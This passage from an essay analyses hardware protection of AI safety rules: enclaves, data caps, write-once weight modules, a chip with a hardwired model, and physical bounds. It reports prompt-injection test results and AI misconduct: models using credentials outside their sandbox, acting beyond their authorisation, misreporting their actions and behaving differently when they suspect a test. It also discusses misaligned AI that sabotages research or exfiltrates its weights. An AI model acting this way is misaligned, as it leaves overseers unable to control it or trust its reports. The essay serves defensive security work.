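- **An isolated network.** The network for developing and running the most sensitive models has no connection to the outside. It may link several sites, but only through encrypted lines with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series.
- **Weight enclaves.** Systems that can read a protected model's weights are in a separate part of that network, each enclave within a single site.
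- **Signed code only.** A program can run in an enclave only after people have tested and signed it, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- **Two-person approval.** Two authorised people must approve critical operations on the models.
- **A cap on outbound data.** Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an intruder controls all the software inside.

Some of these measures would also protect safety rules. An enforcer running in an enclave would need a signature, so an intruder could not simply replace it with another program. But a system prompt is text rather than code that the processor runs, so the requirement to sign code doesn't clearly cover it. The draft also lets each organisation decide which actions need two people, though it emphasises models and the keys that protect them. An operator who wants the same protection for safety rules would have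 to include changes to them among those actions.

Thiergart and colleagues count AI systems that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but they state that "this revision does not include mitigations specific to misaligned AI", meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They expect the defences against states to cover much of this threat, and plan to address it more directly later. The overlap is clearest for theft, because an AI trying to send out its own weights would face the same cap as a spy. It is less clear for sabotage, because the draft's main use case is a company whose AI does nearly all of its AI research, and such an AI might write much of the code that people are then asked to sign.

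The hardware isn't ready either. SL5 requires accelerators to protect a model even if an intruder has taken over the computer they are plugged into. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of that protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Current chips also have no defence against an intruder who combines authorised operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such protections take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

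### Why a speed limit doesn't protect rules

The cap on outbound data works because a model's weights are usually far larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave. The draft gives no figure for the cap, so suppose it is 1 megabit (a million bits) per second and the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

An intruder would have to use the whole connection for three months, which should be easy to notice. But the attackers imagined in the draft have years to work. If they used only a tenth of the connection to stay hidden, they would need about two and a half years, so a cautious operator might choose a lower cap.

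A file of safety rules might be 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. At the same speed, it crosses in 0.08 seconds. Lowering the cap makes no practical difference to this problem:

| Speed limit | 1 terabyte of weights | 10-kilobyte rule file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.08 seconds |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 8 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | About 250,000 years | 22 hours |

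At 1 bit per second, the model could send only about one character every eight seconds, so it would be useless. Even at that speed, an intruder could replace the word "deny" with "allow" in less than a minute.

The speed limit also applies only to data leaving the enclave. It protects the weights from theft, but it doesn't stop someone from sending in data to change the rules. The rules need a barrier that works regardless of message size, such as a signature check, a physical gate or a one-way link that only carries data out of the rule store.

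### A module that holds the weights

Some safety rules exist only in a model's weights, and the small memories described earlier could not hold a large model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal for the secure weight module, a single tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations. Other machines could send it questions and receive answers, but could not run their own programs on it or read the weights.

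The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only circuits for running this type of model. It would store the weights in write-once memory and use separate working memory for questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections between the two would stop the weights from leaking into the working memory. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations.

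Gekker and colleagues designed the module mainly to prevent theft, but a write-once store should also prevent remote tampering with learned rules. They point out that a few training examples can remove a model's safeguards without reducing its abilities. An intruder who could not write to the weights could not retrain the model in place. Operators would still have to install new models. If "write-once" means permanently written, as with fuses, each new model needs a new memory. If the store can accept new weights after a reset, the loading step needs its own protection. A physical gate would suit that step well because operators replace models far less often than they edit prompts.

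Experts at a 14-person workshop ranked the module eighth in importance among priorities for AI security. It did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also took into account how difficult each project would be and how much work others were already doing. With so few participants, the exact rank means little, but ranking higher for importance than for cost-effectiveness fits how long the module is expected to take to build. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to 4 years for the tamper resistance alone, and think a complete module is probably several years from production.

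Even a finished module would not stop two kinds of attack. A carefully written prompt could still lead the model to misbehave for the length of a conversation. An attacker could also collect enough of the model's answers to train a similar model elsewhere, a technique called distillation. The original's weights would be untouched, but the attacker could train the copy without the safety rules.

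## Can rules that nobody has altered still fail to govern?

An AI can break its safety rules even when no attacker has changed, stolen or copied anything. Write protection keeps a stored rule from changing, but something still has to read the rule and apply it to a particular action. How much security write protection provides therefore depends on what reads and applies the rule.

### What write protection secures for each kind of rule

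A write-protected system prompt can reach the model word for word at the start of every conversation. However, the model receives it in the same sequence of text as user messages, web pages and tool output, and no hardware makes the model give the system prompt more weight. Developers train models to favour the prompt, which works most of the time. Even when a model does favour the prompt, it can misinterpret a rule. Suppose the prompt forbids sharing customer data, and a user asks for the average order in a village where the company has one customer. The model may fail to identify this average as customer data.

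A write-protected filter model keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 99% of dangerous requests but blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks are mistakes.

Operators want to keep adjusting a filter like that. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of its model Fable 5.2 than with version 5.1, and that the company considers the safeguards equally robust. If the safeguards are equally robust and users were making similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, and a filter in read-only memory would still be making them.

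A policy program is more predictable than a filter model, but it covers only what its writers foresaw. If it lists forbidden actions, it allows any harmful action missing from the list. Listing permitted actions instead blocks unforeseen ones, but an agent may still cause harm by combining permitted actions. For example, an assistant allowed to read customer records and email suppliers can email the records to a supplier. Wang and colleagues do not address this problem because they assume that people can write adequate rules.

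A rule can also lose its effect when the thing it refers to changes. Even if the earlier rule about backups had named the right folder, it would stop protecting the backups once an administrator moved them. An intruder with permission to move files could do this deliberately without altering the rule.

As with the secure weight module, read-only weights rule out retraining in place, but the model's output also depends on its context:

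output = f(weights, context)

Write protection protects only the weights. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions and read them into the context in later ones. A false note can change an agent's behaviour in every later session, and restarting the machine doesn't remove it. To the user this may look like retraining, although no weight has changed. Erasing the notes is easier than repairing a model, but somebody first has to notice that one is false.

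### A language model wired into a chip

Weights are hardest to change when they are part of a chip's wiring. In February 2026 Taalas, a Toronto start-up, announced the HC1, a chip that hardwires Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights. Developers can already use the chip through a chatbot and an online service. AMD has since bought the company for up to $2.9 billion, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), but hasn't said when its own products will use the technology.

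The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains that the weights are in mask ROM, so no command can change them. Ordinary working memory beside the ROM holds the context and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Bajic confirms in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 supports low-rank adapters, the most common type.

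A low-rank adapter leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A. For an input x, the result is

Wx + B(Ax) = (W + BA)x

This is what the model would compute if someone had rewritten W as W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter in which B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096 has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Gekker and colleagues warn that a little retraining can remove a model's safeguards, and their warning may therefore apply to the HC1 too if an intruder can load an adapter.

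Taalas keeps the details of its design secret, but XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency*, which is partly inference, describes two more adjustable parts. The ROM may store short codes instead of weights, and a rewritable lookup table would give the weight for each code. Changing one entry would then change every weight that uses its code. The chip also loads layer maps, at start-up or later, that control how its components connect.

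| Part of the chip | Can it change after manufacture? |
|---|---|
| Weights, or the codes that stand for them | No |
| Context | Yes, in every conversation |
| Adapters | Yes |
| Lookup tables and layer maps | Yes, according to XPU.pub |

An operator who wants the model's learned rules to stay fixed would also have to protect every adjustable part except the context. The lookup tables are small. The one in XPU.pub's example has 256 entries of 16 bits, or 512 bytes, so 24 of them would fit in the 12 kilobytes of fuses described earlier. Adapters are larger, and the working memory that holds them loses its contents when the power goes off, so another device has to supply them at each start. That device could be a rule store with a one-way link and a physical gate.

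If everything were locked permanently, correcting the model would require a new chip. The Next Platform reports that making one means changing two layers of metal in the design, and that customers can go from finished weights to working cards in two months. Paresh Kharya, Taalas' vice president of products, says that training a model costs 100 times as much as customised chips "in reasonable volumes". At that ratio, the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million. The ratio can't hold for every model, because a chip costs about the same to make however little its model cost to train. It also leaves out the work of retraining the model and replacing the cards in every machine.

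Large models would be harder to correct. Taalas expects its next chip to hold 20 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips. Because retraining usually changes weights throughout a model, the operator would probably have to replace all 50.

The built-in model may also behave differently from the one its developer tested. Bajic says that Taalas compressed Llama's weights to 3 and 6 bits each, which reduced the quality of its answers somewhat. Safety tests done on the original model should therefore be repeated on the chip before an operator relies on it.

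### Tests of rules that nobody had changed

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested each new model. Several from 2026 include prompt-injection tests, which measure how often a model obeys instructions that testers planted. The developer's rules for the model stay unchanged during these tests.

How well a model resists attacks depends heavily on where it is working. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost always succeed, so some test cases were probably much harder to attack than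 others.

Newer models do much better. A browser agent using Opus 4.8 obeyed the attacker in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

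A more general test by the security company Gray Swan did find successful attacks on every model listed below. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
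| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

For a single attempt on Opus 5, the rate was 0.2%. At that rate, an agent that came across 1,000 such attacks would obey about two.

Models also overstep their limits when nobody is attacking them. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It would also push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even if this might be unsafe. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone had tampered with its rules.

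Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing "laziness", where it gives up when a task gets difficult. A write-protected instruction to ask first would not have guaranteed that the model stayed within scope, because it would still have had to judge which steps needed permission.

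Anthropic tested its models for a similar problem in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep them from reaching anything outside it. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Even the lowest rate amounts to more than 50 scenarios, though Anthropic chose the conditions to tempt the models. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the rate in ordinary use could be higher than in these results. Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

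The improvement from 39% to 3.1% is a good argument against fixing a model permanently. An operator who had put Mythos 5 in silicon would still have the model that left its sandbox in 39% of scenarios. But new versions can be worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 records that, as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. A physical gate at least lets an operator keep the old model until the new one passes the operator's own tests.

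### "Can't" beside "should"

Some researchers doubt that better training can ever close these gaps. Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that rules in software have fundamental limits and need physical bounds as well. This short paper for the AIES conference on AI ethics describes ongoing work and only outlines its proofs.

Young first asks whether an AI can check that it has understood its rules. In a simplified version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the rules restrict which meanings can go together. The AI has to find out whether any combination satisfies all the restrictions. Trying every combination of n terms takes up to 2ⁿ steps, which is about a billion for 30 terms and 10³⁰ for 100. Young shows that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but no known method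 always finds one quickly. An AI that judges its compliance quickly must therefore use shortcuts, which can miss cases.

Young calls this barrier "provably intractable", which is too strong. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it. The result also concerns the hardest cases, which rule writers can avoid. Ten ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each have only 1,024 combinations, and Wang and colleagues' formal notation is meant to remove ambiguity. A more worrying problem seems to be that a successful check finds only a *consistent* meaning, which may not be the one the rule writers intended.

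The other theoretical claim is that no written rule can completely capture an idea such as harm. Let O be whether an action is really harmful and S what the rule says about it. H(O) is the uncertainty about O before anyone consults the rule, measured in bits, and H(O|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the rule provides is

I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S)

Young claims that I(O;S) is always less than H(O) when the concept lies outside the AI system and is ambiguous or depends on context. By the formula, this is true exactly when H(O|S) is above zero, meaning the rule leaves some cases open. Young derives the claim partly from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that also allows the two sides to be equal. The strict inequality therefore has to come from the premise that no rule fully captures a concept outside the system. This premise is plausible for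 harm, which people still can't fully specify in medicine after thousands of years, but the mathematics restates it without proving it.

Young suggests grading a specification by the ratio I(O;S)/H(O). If half of all actions are harmful and a rule correctly judges 90% of both the harmful and the harmless ones, the ratio is about 0.53. However, a rule that got every case wrong would score a perfect 1, because reversing its answers would give the right ones. The ratio also gives a trivial error the same weight as a fatal one, so on its own it would be a poor way to approve safety rules.

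The practical proposal does not depend on either theorem. Young wants hardware to limit a machine's speed, force and reach, whatever its software does. A circuit breaker works this way, tripping at a certain current regardless of any program's instructions. In Young's terms, the hardware sets what the machine "can't" do, while software is still used to try to define what it "should" do.

Such bounds can reduce harm without needing a definition of it. A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 10-kilogram robot arm has 20 joules of energy at 2 metres per second but only 0.2 joules at 0.2 metres per second, where a collision is much less likely to injure anyone. Limiting the voltage to a simple electric motor is one way to limit its speed. But a slow arm can still hand a patient the wrong medicine, and the machine depends on its software rules to prevent that.

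### Physical limits and rules about meaning

A physical bound can enforce a rule if some measurable quantity separates what the rule permits from what it forbids. Speed is such a quantity for "do not move faster than 0.2 metres per second", but none exists for "do not deceive".

An AI agent might truthfully report on Monday, "I ran all the tests and they passed," then send the same sentence on Tuesday without having run any tests. Both messages can produce identical electrical signals, so a circuit that examines only the outgoing signal can't block the false report without also blocking the true one. Slowing the connection doesn't help either, because an AI can deceive someone who asks whether a bridge is safe with a single bit.

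Signals inside the chip might differ between the two days. Anthropic already draws on interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, when it assesses its models. But a circuit would need a learned classifier to decide which internal patterns indicate deception. Like any other filter, the classifier could make mistakes, and write-protecting it would preserve them too.

People have to reduce a rule to something exact before a machine can enforce it, but the rule doesn't have to involve a physical quantity such as speed or force. A payment system can enforce a $1,000 spending limit, but it can't determine whether a $900 purchase was wise.

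Limiting an AI's reach also helps with rules about meaning, but less effectively. An AI with no connection to the public can't deceive the public, though it is no more honest and can still deceive its operators. Cutting that connection could suit a research system but not a chatbot, whose purpose is to talk to the public.

Hardware can also help people detect some lies. The enforcer could record every command it passes on and send the record over a one-way link to a separate machine, where the AI could not edit it. If the AI also had to list its actions in a fixed format, a simple program could compare the list with the record. The comparison would help catch false reports about what the AI had done, one of the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. It would not catch a false statement about anything outside the record, such as a medicine's side effects.
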